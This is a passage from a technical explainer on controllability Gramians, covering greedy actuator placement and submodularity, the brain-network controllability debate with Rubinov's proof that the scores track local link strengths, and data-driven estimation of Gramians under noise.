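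The greedy algorithm's worst-case shortfall depends on how much the inputs overlap. Dutta and colleagues describe the curvature, c, as the largest share of its value that a place can lose because the others are in use. The guarantee then improves to (1 − e^(−c))/c of the best possible value. In the line, node 3 loses the largest share, 46%, so the guarantee is about 80% for any number of inputs.

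### Tests on random systems and the European grid

Summers and colleagues tested the algorithm on random stable systems small enough to check every set. In one system, where the task was to choose 7 of 25 possible input locations, the greedy choice reached about 99% of the best log-determinant and beat 99.93% of all sets. In each of 500 further systems, it beat at least 99.5% of sets. The 63% guarantee explains little of this success, because even the worst set in the first system scored above 63% of the optimum before the scores were shifted to start from zero.

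The model of the European grid describes each bus's generator by its rotor angle and frequency, which gives 148 state variables. The three links with the highest trace were long ones running diagonally across the continent. The next group was concentrated in the sparsely connected southeast. For the log-determinant, the rank of W was first maximised until the system was controllable, and then the greedy algorithm was applied. The ten links chosen this way were generally longer and more evenly spread, and no bus had more than one.

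The difference arises because the trace counts a second link in full even when it acts on the same easy-to-steer directions as the first, while the log-determinant counts it for less. Neither placement is a plan for a real grid, since the model leaves out costs and politics and is valid only near one operating condition.

### Measures without diminishing returns

The smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian is not submodular. In a network of three unlinked nodes, it stays at zero until all three have inputs, so only the third input increases it. A greedy algorithm that uses this measure would have no basis for its first two choices.

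Summers and colleagues give an example in which the nodes are linked, with three possible inputs and

A = [−8 0 −2; 0 −2 −8; 7 0 −3].

Adding an input at node 3 raises the Gramian's smallest eigenvalue by 0.001 if only node 2 already has an input, by 0.037 if only node 1 does, and by 0.033 if both do. The gain from adding an input can therefore rise or fall as other inputs are added to the same network.

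The trace of the inverse Gramian measures average control energy. Its negative is not submodular in general, so an input can save more energy when added later than it would have saved earlier. Summers and colleagues published a proof that it is submodular, but *On (Non)Supermodularity of Average Control Energy* (Olshevsky, 2016) showed that both the proof and the result were wrong.

The proof assumed that if one matrix is at least as large as another in every direction, the same is true of their squares. This holds for positive numbers but not for matrices. Olshevsky uses the pair

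U = [10 6; 6 10] and V = [80 0; 0 11].

V is larger than U in every direction, but V² is smaller than U² along the last coordinate axis, because the lower-right entry of V² is 11² = 121 and that of U² is 6² + 10² = 136.

From such a pair he built a stable system with two state variables and five inputs. Inputs 3 and 4 join either inputs 1 and 2 or inputs 1, 2 and 5:

| Inputs already present | tr(W⁻¹) before | tr(W⁻¹) after | Reduction |
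|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.004557 | 0.001109 | 0.003449 |
| 1, 2 and 5 | 0.004080 | 0.000571 | 0.003509 |

Adding the same two inputs reduces control energy more when input 5 is already present. This is a counterexample to diminishing returns, because if returns diminished for every single input, they would also diminish for a pair. Olshevsky then extended the counterexample to a symmetric six-node network in which each input enters at one node.

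The difference in the table is less than 2%, but it can be much larger. Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros withdrew the theorem in *Correction to "On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks"* and gave a five-node counterexample. When nodes 3 and 5 have inputs, adding an input at node 2 lowers the trace of the inverse from 515 to 388, a reduction of 127. When node 4 also has an input, adding one at node 2 lowers the trace from 420 to 226, a reduction of 194. The correction does not affect the results for the trace, the log-determinant and the rank, but it lists the same error in papers on network rigidity and noise resistance.

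### Guarantees for the remaining measures

The greedy algorithm often works well even for measures that are not submodular. In *Performance guarantees for greedy maximization of non-submodular controllability metrics*, Summers and Kamgarpour (2017) tried to explain this with the submodularity ratio, γ, which compares the gains from adding several input locations separately with the gain from adding them together. A ratio of 1 means that the measure is submodular, and a ratio near 0 means that locations may add far more together than separately. The greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the largest possible gain, and somewhat more if a form of curvature is below 1.

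For average energy, Summers and Kamgarpour proved that γ is above zero if the existing inputs make the system controllable. Their lower bound on γ contains the square of the ratio between the smallest and largest eigenvalues that W can have. In a large network with few drivers, that ratio may be a millionth or less, so the bound is at most 10⁻¹², which is too small to give a useful guarantee. For the smallest eigenvalue, their bound is zero unless every input could control the whole network by itself.

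In simulations by Summers and Kamgarpour, the greedy algorithm averaged over 90% of the optimum for both measures in random networks of 16 nodes with 4 inputs. They also tested average energy on 5,000 random pairs of sets in networks of 50 nodes and found no violation of submodularity. Counterexamples may be rare in typical networks, although random sampling could easily miss them. Summers and Kamgarpour also added a small multiple of the identity matrix to keep W invertible, which caps the computed energy.

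### Placement under an energy limit

A planner may want to find the fewest inputs that meet a required standard, instead of the best set of a given size. In *Minimal Actuator Placement with Bounds on Control Effort*, Tzoumas, Rahimian and colleagues (2014) look for the fewest drivers that keep log det(W⁻¹) below a limit, which keeps the volume of reachable states above a minimum. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, as is choosing the best set of a given size.

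Their method needs no starting set of inputs. They scale W down so that all its eigenvalues are at most one half, then add a tiny number, ε, to each. This makes the score finite for every set and keeps it submodular. A direction that the inputs cannot reach has an eigenvalue of only ε. If ε is small enough, that eigenvalue alone pushes the score past the limit, so any set that meets the limit makes the system controllable.

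The greedy algorithm adds drivers until the score meets the limit. For a range of limits and networks, it uses at most on the order of log n times the minimum number of drivers. In the line of four nodes, if the limit is the volume that nodes 1 and 3 achieve, the algorithm picks nodes 2, 1 and 3 in that order, so it uses three drivers when nodes 1 and 3 would be enough.

The journal version of the paper claimed diminishing returns for average energy instead of volume, but Olshevsky's six-node example contradicts that claim. The results for volume are unaffected.

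### Changing the links instead

If the input points are fixed, it may still be possible to change the network between them. Bahavarnia, Nadeem and Taha do this for models of power grids in *Improving Power Systems Controllability via Edge Centrality Measures* (2025). In these grids, electronic devices can alter how strongly a line couples two generators. Because finding the best combination of changes would again require an exhaustive search, they calculate how much a small change to each line would improve the trace, the log-determinant or the average energy, and then modify the most influential lines.

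The ranking comes from *Encoding Impact of Network Modification on Controllability via Edge Centrality Matrix* (Chanekar and Cortés, 2021), which shows that a link's influence is a sum of separate contributions from the inputs, so one can see which inputs a link helps. Chanekar and Cortés also consider weakening links to make a network harder to steer from nodes that an attacker controls.

### Adding and removing one input at a time

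Because returns diminish, the value of an input point under the log-determinant depends on which inputs are already in place. In the line, node 3 adds 1 bit if it is installed first or after node 1, but 0.75 bits after node 2. Node 2 is the best single choice, but the best pair excludes it, so someone who installs node 2 first and never moves it cannot reach the best pair.

Removing inputs one at a time can be just as misleading. Suppose two inputs enter at the same node, which is the only node that matters, and each alone gives W = 99. By the same formula in bits, either input alone gives 3.3 bits and both together give 3.8. Removing one loses only 0.5 bits, while removing both loses all 3.8, so switching off each input in turn would make neither look important. For any submodular measure that is zero with no inputs, the losses from removing each input separately add up to at most the value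 of all the inputs together, and their individual values add up to at least that much.

Removing inputs one at a time overstates the value of inputs that complement each other. If one input cancels another's side effect, removing either makes the target unreachable, so each appears to be responsible for the whole result. In the five-node example, an input at node 2 lowers the average energy by 127 or 194, depending on whether node 4 also has an input. Only the trace gives each input a value that does not depend on the others, because it ignores whether inputs duplicate or complement one another.

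## What happened when brain researchers used these measures

Brain researchers have applied Gramian measures to real data more widely than researchers in any other field. Since 2015, they have used maps of the brain's wiring to calculate which regions can steer the rest, and have linked the results to intelligence, illness and brain stimulation. Critics soon objected that the two most popular scores contain little information beyond how strongly each region is connected, and a proof published in 2025 largely supports their objection.

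### The claim that regions have distinct control roles

For *Controllability of structural brain networks* (2015), Gu, Pasqualetti and colleagues scanned eight adults three times each with a type of MRI that tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres. They reconstructed 100,000 fibre paths per person, divided the brain into 234 regions and used the number of paths between two regions as the strength of their link. Such scans cannot show which way a fibre carries signals, so every link has the same strength in both directions and A is symmetric.

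The state is the level of activity in each region. It follows the usual linear model, with A scaled down so that activity fades. An input might be magnetic stimulation, something the person sees or hears, or training in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching it.

Gu and colleagues calculated each region's average controllability, which is the trace of the Gramian W when that region is the only driver and there is no time limit. Karrer, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *A practical guide to methodological considerations in the controllability of structural brain networks*, explain that researchers use the trace in place of the average energy because the inverse of W is hard to compute with few drivers. They acknowledge that the trace measures amplification rather than steering.

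Modal controllability comes from the eigenvectors of A. Each eigenvector is a pattern of activity that fades without changing shape, and the size of its eigenvalue λⱼ is the fraction that remains after one step. If vᵢⱼ is the weight of region i in pattern j, the score is

modal controllability of region i = Σⱼ (1 − λⱼ²) vᵢⱼ²

The factor 1 − λⱼ² is largest for patterns that fade fast. Sustaining these patterns takes more input, so researchers take a high score to indicate an ability to push the brain into hard-to-reach states.

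Average controllability was higher in regions with greater node strength, the sum of a region's link strengths (correlation 0.91), and modal controllability was lower in them (−0.99). Gu and colleagues found almost the same correlations in 85 other adults and in a map of the macaque brain. A third, less common score, for regions on the borders between clusters, was almost unrelated to node strength.

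Gu and colleagues then sorted the 30 highest-scoring regions on each measure into eight functional systems, adjusting for system size. The default mode system, which is most active at rest, held 30% of the top regions for average controllability. Two systems for the effortful control of thought together held 32% of the top regions for modal controllability, though an even spread would put 25% in any two systems. The researchers suggested that default mode regions move the brain smoothly between many easily reached states, while the control systems switch it to difficult ones. This interpretation assumes that control energy reflects mental effort, which they proposed only as a possibility.

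### An energy of 10²³

Gu and colleagues also asked whether a single region could drive the whole brain to any state. With one region as the driver, the smallest eigenvalue of W averaged 2.5 × 10⁻²³, while the largest was always at least 1. They concluded that one region could control the brain in theory, but that this would be extremely hard in practice. They reported that the smallest eigenvalues differed unpredictably between scans of the same person, although their order of magnitude was stable.

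Tu, Rocha and colleagues (2017), in *Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability*, pointed out that an eigenvalue near 10⁻²³ means an energy near 10²³. Such a large energy is unsurprising, since the exponential bound for symmetric networks gives at least 4 × 10²⁰ units for 234 nodes, one driver and ρ = 0.9. By contrast, raising the driver's own activity by one unit, with the other regions free to end anywhere, takes at most one unit of energy.

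The exact figure means little, because when the largest eigenvalue is around 1, rounding errors are around 10⁻¹⁶, far larger than anything near 10⁻²³. Tu and colleagues repeated the calculation on four public collections of brain maps with 66 to 264 regions. They could not distinguish the smallest eigenvalues from zero, and W had no usable inverse.

They then added drivers until W became invertible, which took about 16% to 28% of the regions. The order in which they added drivers made little difference. In one collection with 110 regions, they needed 29 to 31 drivers whether they started with the most central regions, the least central or a random choice. Random networks of the same size needed about 28. Tu and colleagues concluded that controlling a brain network always takes more than one region and that the wiring pattern plays no special role.

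The calculation cannot support the first of these conclusions. Sun and Motter had found that the same kind of computation fails when fewer than about a fifth of the nodes are drivers, even in networks that one driver is known to control. The threshold in the brain maps is very similar, so it probably reflects the precision of the arithmetic.

### The same relation in randomised networks

In a more damaging test, Tu and colleagues shuffled the link strengths among all pairs of regions, which destroys the brain's pattern of wiring, and recalculated the two scores. Average controllability still rose with node strength and modal controllability still fell with it, as in the real brains. The scores were also indistinguishable in value from the real ones.

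Tu and colleagues also tested the claim about functional systems. In a map of 66 regions, they calculated each system's share of the 30 highest-scoring regions, then did the same for networks rewired without changing each region's number of links. The two sets of shares correlated at 0.7, and the researchers concluded that the systems have no specific control roles. This evidence is weaker, because 30 regions are almost half of 66, so the shares would resemble the sizes of the systems whatever the scores measured.

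### The reply and the rejoinder

Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett replied in *RE: Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability* (2019) that the critique hardly disputed any of the original conclusions and, if anything, strengthened them. Gu and colleagues had already written that control from one region would be extremely hard in practice, so needing a huge amount of energy to do it did not refute their conclusions.

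The reply argued that numerical failure can't settle whether one region is enough in theory, because a computer can fail to invert a matrix that has an inverse. Settling the question requires a proof. Lin's theory of structural controllability would supply one, but it assumes that every link strength can vary independently, whereas in a symmetric network each link must have the same strength in both directions. Menara, Gu and colleagues (2017) extended the theory to symmetric networks in *On Structural Controllability of Symmetric (Brain) Networks*.

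In the journal version of their critique, Tu and colleagues had noted that the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring and signal directions biologists know precisely, needs about 7% of its neurons as drivers. Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett replied that the worm's network needs more drivers because it is simpler, and that more complex networks are easier to control. They also compared brain networks with several kinds of random network and found clearly different combinations of scores, which suggested that controllability does depend on features specific to the brain.

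Suweis, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Brain Controllability*, accepted that a proof could settle a question that their calculations could not. But they objected that the new method had so far covered only one region in one network, whereas the 2015 study had scored every region as a possible sole driver. They added that they had meant to show only that the original method did not justify the claim that one region is enough, and had never meant to prove that one region is too few. This position was milder than the one they took in 2017.

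One of the arguments made by Suweis and colleagues fails because values that spread over several orders of magnitude can all be positive and have a standard deviation larger than their mean. Gu and colleagues had reported a standard deviation of 4.8 × 10⁻²³, which was larger than the mean, and Suweis and colleagues inferred that some of the eigenvalues must have been negative, which is impossible for a true Gramian.

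Their practical objection is stronger. The linear model holds, at best, near one state of the brain, and an input with an energy of 10²³ would push the brain far outside that range. Proving that such an input exists therefore doesn't show what a clinician could do with a stimulator. The worm's network contains 7.2% of all possible links and the human networks contain 7.7%, so by that standard neither is simpler.

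Suweis and colleagues also explained why the two sides disagreed about random networks. Tu and colleagues had rearranged the brain's own link strengths, while Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett had drawn new ones from a distribution they had estimated from brain data. Suweis and colleagues simulated 100 networks of each of three random types and found that the scores separated the types with one set of link strengths but not with another. A difference between brains and random networks can therefore come entirely from the link strengths rather than the pattern of wiring.

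Suweis and colleagues recommended that anyone who uses controllability scores include simpler network measures in the same analysis. One study, for example, had reported that the controllability of a brain region influenced how magnetic stimulation there affected people's use of language. Since the scores correlate almost perfectly with node strength, node strength might explain that result equally well.

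### Why the scores follow the connections

*Path-dependent connectivity, not modularity, consistently predicts controllability of structural brain networks* (Patankar, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports even stronger correlations between node strength and controllability than Gu and colleagues found. In a data set with links measured by the quality of the fibre paths, node strength had a correlation of 0.986 with average controllability and −0.998 with modal controllability. In another, with links measured by the number of paths, the correlations were 0.984 and −0.993.

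Rubinov (2025), in *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience*, proved why. The proof concerns the sum of a region's squared link strengths, which Rubinov calls the second degree. For modal controllability it takes a few lines. Multiplying out the formula gives

Σⱼ (1 − λⱼ²) vᵢⱼ² = Σⱼ vᵢⱼ² − Σⱼ λⱼ² vᵢⱼ²

The first sum on the right is 1, because each region's squared weights in a symmetric network add up to 1 across all the patterns. The second is the i-th diagonal entry of A², because A² has the same eigenvectors as A and the squares of its eigenvalues. By the rule for multiplying matrices, that entry is also Σⱼ aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ, which in a symmetric network equals Σⱼ aᵢⱼ². So

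modal controllability of region i = 1 − Σⱼ aᵢⱼ²

This result is exact. The eigenvectors, which depend on the structure of the whole network, no longer appear, and only the region's own links remain. The rest of the brain matters only through the factor that scales A.

In a symmetric network, average controllability, the total squared response to a unit impulse at region i, is the i-th diagonal entry of

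I + A² + A⁴ + A⁶ + …

and its first two terms give 1 + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ². The later terms describe longer routes through the network. In Rubinov's version of the model, the most persistent pattern loses half its size at each step, so each later term is at most a quarter of the one before. Together they add at most a third of Σⱼ aᵢⱼ². In wiring maps averaged over 100 people, average controllability and the sum of squares correlated at 0.999.

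Making activity fade more slowly gives longer routes more influence, but the score still tracks node strength. The slowest-fading pattern then dominates the sum, and a region's weight in that pattern correlates strongly with its node strength (0.92 in Rubinov's data).

A network of three regions shows what the scores don't measure. Region 1 has a link of strength 0.4 to region 2 and a link of strength 0.2 to region 3, and there are no other links.

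| Driver | Node strength | Sum of squares | Modal controllability | Average controllability | Worst-case energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 | infinite |
| Region 2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 1.20 | 154 |
| Region 3 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.05 | 150 |

The two scores rank the regions in opposite orders, and both orders follow from the links alone. Region 1 has the highest average controllability, yet it cannot control the network. Region 2 always receives twice as much of region 1's input as region 3 does, so no input there can set the two separately. Modal controllability ranks the regions correctly here, but its values of 0.80 and 0.84 don't show that one driver can control the network and the other cannot.

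The claim that some regions specialise in easy transitions and others in hard ones therefore states the same fact in two ways. Regions with a large sum of squares score high on average controllability and low on modal controllability, and regions with a small sum do the reverse. *Metabolic syndrome severity and the energetic cost of brain network transitions* still uses both scores. Its formula for average controllability adds up the same squared weights vᵢⱼ² as modal controllability, but divides each by 1 − λⱼ² instead of multiplying by it. The study describes modal controllability as access to slow, persistent patterns, although the modal formula gives those patterns the least weight.

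The proof also explains why Tu and colleagues found the same relation in randomised networks. The relation holds in every symmetric network whose regions have broadly similar mixes of strong and weak links. Where the mixes differ, regions with the same node strength can have different sums of squares. For example, ten links of 0.1 and two links of 0.5 both give a node strength of 1, but their sums of squares are 0.1 and 0.5.

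This difference explains an apparent exception. Patankar and colleagues found that after correcting for node strength, both scores still correlated with weighted subgraph centrality, a measure that counts all routes from a region back to itself. For modal controllability, the remaining correlation was −0.80 in one data set and −0.95 in the other. Rubinov showed that this centrality is itself approximately a function of the sum of squares, so it and the scores still share that quantity after the correction. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the scores capture larger structures in the network.

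### Predicting intelligence

Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the use of acquired knowledge. In 2018, the psychologist Aron Barbey linked crystallised intelligence to average controllability and fluid intelligence to modal controllability, arguing that new problems require hard-to-reach states. If a high score on one measure almost always comes with a low score on the other, the two measures cannot explain two different abilities.

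Ng, Feusner and Hawco (2026), in *Structural and dynamic functional controllability*, tested the theory on 945 young adults from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans, after excluding five who lacked wiring scans. For each person, they calculated the two scores and node strength in 360 regions, using the wiring map and six other networks that describe which regions tend to be active together. They then used a statistical model to predict test results for people whose data they had not used to fit it.

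Average and modal controllability predicted fluid intelligence almost equally well, and the same was true for crystallised intelligence. Neither measure differed significantly from node strength. All three predicted general intelligence, the part that different tests share, better than they predicted fluid or crystallised intelligence. With the wiring maps alone, controllability explained a slightly larger share of the variance than node strength did, by about 0.006. The difference grew to about 0.013 when Ng and colleagues kept very many or very few of the links, mainly because node strength then predicted worse.

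The choice of network mattered far more. For general intelligence, replacing the wiring map with the six activity networks raised the explained share by 0.12 to 0.13, whichever measure they used. But a link in an activity network is only a statistical association. Using such a network as A assumes that stimulating one region would affect another in proportion to how closely their activity normally matches. That assumption would fail if the activity of two regions matched because both were responding to a third.

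Ng and colleagues stress that the study did not test whether control energy corresponds to mental effort. The study does show that the scores can predict intelligence without revealing anything about control, because node strength predicts it about as well and involves no inputs, targets or energy.

### What the defenders can point to

The near-perfect correlations come from comparing regions after averaging over people. When Ng and colleagues compared people within each region, the scores generally correlated moderately with node strength, so the scores might still carry separate information about individuals. Other studies have reported meaningful differences between individuals in these scores.

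Rubinov's identity limits this defence. It holds in every brain, so anything modal controllability adds to node strength must come from the squares of the links or from the scaling of A. The usual scaling depends on the largest eigenvalue of each person's whole network, so a stronger link anywhere in the brain can lower the average controllability of a distant region whose own links are unchanged. Such differences between people may be real and useful for prediction, but a researcher could obtain them from the sum of the squared links and the largest eigenvalue.

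A better defence is to abandon the two scores and calculate the energy of particular transitions. Podschun, Betzel and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Role of the Rich Club in Network Control of Neurocognitive States*, did this for 98 people, using activity patterns from brain scans taken during seven tasks. They expected the brain's "rich club", its 22 best-connected regions out of 219, to do much of the steering. To test this, they kept those regions in the network but gave them no input, then did the same with sets of 22 other regions.

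Contrary to what Podschun and colleagues expected, the transitions needed significantly more energy when 22 weakly connected regions received no input than when the rich club received none. This held for several definitions of the rich club, several ways of choosing the comparison sets and a range of time horizons. The team suggests that the rich club serves as a passive route for activity, which other regions can easily control because so many links lead into it.

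The full calculation contradicts the idea that hubs are in control, and average controllability could not have revealed this. The number of connections may still explain much of the result, but with less connected regions being the better places for input. A weakly connected region receives little through its links, so it is hard to move without an input of its own. Lindmark and Altafini gave the same reason for making such nodes drivers. The comparison swapped one set of regions for another but kept the same wiring, so it cannot show how much the pattern of wiring matters.

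Energy calculations can also reduce to a property of single regions. If every region receives input and there is no deadline, W is the sum I + A² + A⁴ + …, whose inverse is I − A². The least energy needed to activate region i alone is then 1 − Σⱼ aᵢⱼ², which equals its modal controllability. Patankar and colleagues calculated this kind of energy with a short deadline, and in their first data set it correlated with node strength at −0.998, the same figure as for modal controllability. A high modal score therefore means that other regions contribute little to activating this one, which is different from being able to drive the rest of the brain into difficult states.

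Calculations with a restricted set of drivers and realistic targets avoid this collapse, but they depend more on the modeller's choices. Using data from ten people, Karrer and colleagues compared a model that advances in discrete time steps with one that changes continuously. The average controllability of regions correlated at 0.99 or more between the two models, but the correlation for minimum energy fell as low as 0.33 at short horizons. Even within the continuous model, the energies of regions at some short horizons correlated negatively with their energies at long horizons, with correlations as low as −0.71.

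Researchers can also look at the whole range of eigenvalues. *Persistent homology broadens the controllable subspace in human structural connectomes* compares drivers chosen for their node strength with drivers chosen because they lie on large loops in the wiring. The average energies differed by only about 0.2%, but in all 70 people the loop-based sets spread their influence over nearly one more effective direction. They kept this advantage when the best-connected regions were removed. They also reached states centred on the visual cortex with less energy, though the strength-based sets did better for some other states. In this study, the Gramian therefore provided information that ranking regions by node strength does not.

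The similar average energies give limited information about how the choices of drivers differ. With at most five drivers, most directions probably have calculated energies near the cap of 100,000 units, so the average is close to the cap for almost any choice of drivers. This would also explain why the averages became more alike when the researchers divided the brain into more regions.

Another fix is to give a single driver region less to control. *Low-dimensional controllability of brain networks* targets a few broad patterns of activity instead of the activity of all 214 regions. The patterns range from differences between large parts of the brain to contrasts between neighbouring regions. They are outputs, so the relevant matrix is the output Gramian, RWR′. In wiring maps of 6,134 people from the UK Biobank, a British health study, the smallest eigenvalue of the full Gramian, W, was negative,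 which can only be numerical error. With about five patterns or fewer, the smallest eigenvalue of the output Gramian was positive for every driver region.

The method leaves the rest of the state uncontrolled. The study simulated steering a stroke patient's brain from rest to the activity recorded while the patient imagined moving a hand. With one driver and few patterns, the simulated brain reached the chosen patterns accurately, but its overall activity bore little resemblance to the target. The method suits questions about broad patterns, and its results can be computed reliably. Its map of influential regions differs from the one based on the full W, but rounding error dominated the full-W map, so the difference is not evidence that the new map is right.

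### What a measure has to beat

Two checks would have exposed the weakness of average and modal controllability at the start. A measure of steering capacity must predict some outcome outside the model better than a count of connections does, and it must give different results for the real network and a randomised one.

For the count, the analyst should try the number of links, their total strength and the sum of their squared strengths, and include them in the same analysis as the new measure. The outcome must be observed, ideally in an experiment where someone applies an input and records what changes. It can't be another quantity calculated from the same matrix A, because algebra may guarantee that the two agree.

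The result of a comparison with randomised networks depends on which properties of the real network the analyst preserves. Karrer and colleagues described three options and generated 1,000 random networks for each. The first preserves the number and strength of each region's links, the second preserves the relation between distance and link strength, and the third approximately preserves both strength and distance. If the random networks have different link strengths from the real one, as in the reply by Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett, a difference in scores may be unrelated to the wiring. If they preserve each region's set of link strengths exactly and A is scaled by the same factor, modal controllability cannot change.

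The trace of W passes these checks in some networks. In a one-way line of ten nodes where each link doubles the signal, the first nine nodes each have one outgoing link of the same strength, so counting outgoing links would not distinguish them. But the trace is 349,525 for an input at the first node and 5 for an input at the ninth, because the first node's signal passes through nine links and the ninth node's through only one. The brain scores reduced to measures of local connections because the maps were symmetric and activity faded.

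Social networks are often directed, and signals in them can grow as people pass them on, so a Gramian measure may be more useful there. It would still have to predict outcomes better than simpler measures do. Suppose an analyst reports that a program that ranks posts has a larger W than a group of campaigners on the same platform. The obvious simpler measure is the number of accounts each can reach. If reach alone predicts the changes in opinion just as well, the Gramian adds the assumptions used to construct A without improving the prediction.

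## Measuring the Gramian when no model is known

Nobody has the matrices A and B for a social system. But the Gramian W depends only on how the state responds to inputs, so anyone who can apply inputs and record the responses can measure it.

### Small pushes and recorded responses

Engineers call a Gramian measured from responses an empirical Gramian. They build it as follows:

1. Let the system settle into a resting state.
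2. Give one input a brief push of size c and leave the other inputs alone.
3. At every step up to the deadline, record how far each state variable is from its resting value.
4. Multiply each step's list of deviations by its own transpose. This gives a matrix, the outer product, whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th deviation times the j-th. Divide it by c².
5. Do the same for the other inputs, and add up the matrices from all inputs and steps.

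In the two-room flat, heating the near room by one degree gives deviations of (1, 0) at first and (0.5, 0.2) an hour later. Their outer products are [1 0; 0 0] and [0.25 0.1; 0.1 0.04], which add up to the W that the formula gave for two hours. This method and the formula agree for every linear system. A unit push at input j moves the state by bⱼ, the j-th column of B, and k steps later the deviation is Aᵏbⱼ. Summing the outer products of these deviations over all inputs and steps gives the series for W. The push size c doesn't affect the result, because the outer products grow in proportion to c² and are then divided by c².

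In *A subspace approach to balanced truncation for model reduction*, Lall, Marsden and Glavaški (2002) used this kind of data, from simulations or experiments, to shrink large nonlinear models. Their method keeps the directions that matter for how inputs affect outputs, and for linear systems it is the same as the standard method. In *emgr*, Himpe (2016) describes free software that calculates empirical Gramians by pushing each input up and down by several amounts and averaging the results.

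In a nonlinear system, the size of the push matters. The room that keeps half its warmth each hour becomes nonlinear if its heater's effect levels off, so that an input of u adds u/(1 + |u|) degrees. Over two hours, a push of 0.1 then gives an empirical Gramian of 1.03, and a push of 1 gives 0.31. No input can warm this room by 1.5 degrees in that time, because each hour's heating adds less than one degree and half of the first hour's warmth leaks away. Yet the average of the two Gramians, 0.67, gives an energy of 3.3 units for doing so. The empirical Gramian of a nonlinear system therefore describes typical responses to pushes of the chosen sizes, and the energies calculated from it may be wrong. Kashima (2016), in *Noise Response Data Reveal Novel Controllability Gramian for Nonlinear Network Dynamics*, notes that its use for nonlinear systems has no theoretical basis. Pushing one input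 at a time also misses effects that appear only when two inputs act together.

The Gramian can sometimes be calculated by observing a system without applying any input. A unit impulse at a node has the same effect as starting the system with that node at 1 and the others at 0. *Controllability scores of linear time-varying network systems* (2025) uses this to calculate each node's Gramian from input-free trajectories that begin in different states. The method needs as many linearly independent starting states as there are nodes, so a ten-node network requires at least ten trajectories.

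### Regression on recorded inputs

Regression can use any varied record of inputs, so the pushes need not be separate. Let each column of a matrix U list the inputs of one run that started from rest, latest first, and let the matching column of X be the state at the end of that run. Then X = CU, where C is the matrix [B, AB, …, Aᵀ⁻¹B] whose product CC′ is W. Least squares gives the estimate

Ĉ = XU′(UU′)⁻¹

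and ĈĈ′ is the estimate of W. With m inputs and T steps, C has mT columns, so the data must include at least mT independent runs.

*Data-Driven Control of Complex Networks* (Baggio, Bassett and Pasqualetti, 2020) uses this approach to find the least-energy input without knowing the network. The simulations used 100 nodes, of which 5 received inputs and 20 were measured, over a horizon of ten steps. Twenty runs were enough to bring the measured nodes to any target, because any target was then a combination of the final states already observed, and the same combination of the recorded inputs would reach it. Finding the least-energy input took 50 runs, which is mT (5 inputs times 10 steps).

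If some nodes are hidden, A cannot be determined from any amount of data without prior knowledge of the network, but the same regression still gives the Gramian of the measured outputs. Even when every node was measured, estimating A and B first and then calculating the input from them gave much larger errors, up to about 100 in the final state of large, dense networks. This method takes more arithmetic, so rounding errors can build up more.

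Baggio and colleagues also simulated a fault in a model of New England's power grid, which made the generators lose synchrony. They used 4,000 simulated runs with small random disturbances around normal operation to calculate an input lasting a tenth of a second that brought the generators close enough to synchrony to recover by themselves. The grid is nonlinear, so this shows that linear estimates can work near an operating point. The estimates take a lot of data, since C has 3,600 columns here, one for each of the nine generators at each of 400 time steps.

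Baggio and colleagues had far less data for their test on brain scans. The inputs were five movement tasks and a visual cue, and the horizon was 100 steps, so C had 600 columns. Sliding a window along each person's recording gave only about 100 overlapping runs. For the easiest targets, the inputs calculated from data performed almost exactly like those calculated from a fitted linear model. For the hardest targets, the data-based inputs used less energy but missed by more. Because the brain's true dynamics are unknown, the researchers had to measure the misses with the fitted model, which favours the inputs calculated from it.

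### Why the hardest directions are the hardest to measure

Suppose someone measures C for the two-room flat in two runs, heating by one degree in the second hour of one run and in the first hour of the other. Without error, the final states are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.2). The table shows what happens if every thermometer reading is wrong by a tenth of a degree:

| Errors | Run 1 reading | Run 2 reading | Trace of W | Information (bits) | Worst-case energy |
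|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.2) | 1.29 | 0.61 | 31.5 |
| One pattern | (1.1, −0.1) | (0.4, 0.3) | 1.47 | 0.69 | 10 |
| The reverse | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.1) | 1.19 | 0.57 | 1,321 |

The trace changes by at most 14%, while the worst-case energy differs more than a hundredfold between the two patterns of error. The information measure, ½ log₂ det(I + W), is nearly as stable as the trace, because eigenvalues far below 1 hardly affect it.

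Noise causes roughly the same error in Ĉ in every direction, but the effect Ĉ is meant to measure is much smaller in some directions than in others. A unit of energy moves the state by √λ along an eigenvector of W with eigenvalue λ. An error of 0.01 hardly matters if √λ is 1, but it is ten times the size of the effect if √λ is 0.001.

Sharma and Katewa (2026), in *Minimum-Energy Control for Stochastic Linear Systems*, give a bound on the error in Ĉ. Suppose an experimenter applies unit pushes one at a time and repeats each N times, and independent noise of standard deviation σ affects each of the n state variables. With a probability of at least 1 − β, the error in any direction is then at most

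(σ/√N) × (√n + √(mT) + √(2 ln(1/β))).

For 100 nodes, ten inputs, ten steps, σ = 0.01 and 100 repeats of each push, the bound at 95% probability is 0.022. So even after 10,000 runs, the bound cannot distinguish a direction that takes more than about 2,000 units of energy from an unreachable one.

Noise also makes a system look easier to steer than it is. Squaring makes all errors positive, so with this design the noise adds mTσ²/N, on average, to every diagonal entry of the estimated W. In the line of ten nodes that halves its signal at each link, the true entry for the last node is about 0.0000038. With σ = 0.01 and ten steps, an experimenter must repeat each push about 262 times before the added amount falls to the size of the true entry. A line of 20 nodes with 20 steps requires about 550 million repeats. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with distance, as control energy does.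 An experimenter who knows σ can subtract the noise's average contribution, but the remaining random error may make small eigenvalues negative.

Noisy data also cannot show whether a system is controllable. Sharma and Katewa point out that Ĉ almost surely has full rank if it has enough columns. Even if a perfectly insulated wall separated the two rooms, the estimated system would pass Kalman's test, because random errors in the far room's thermometer would look like weak responses to the heater.

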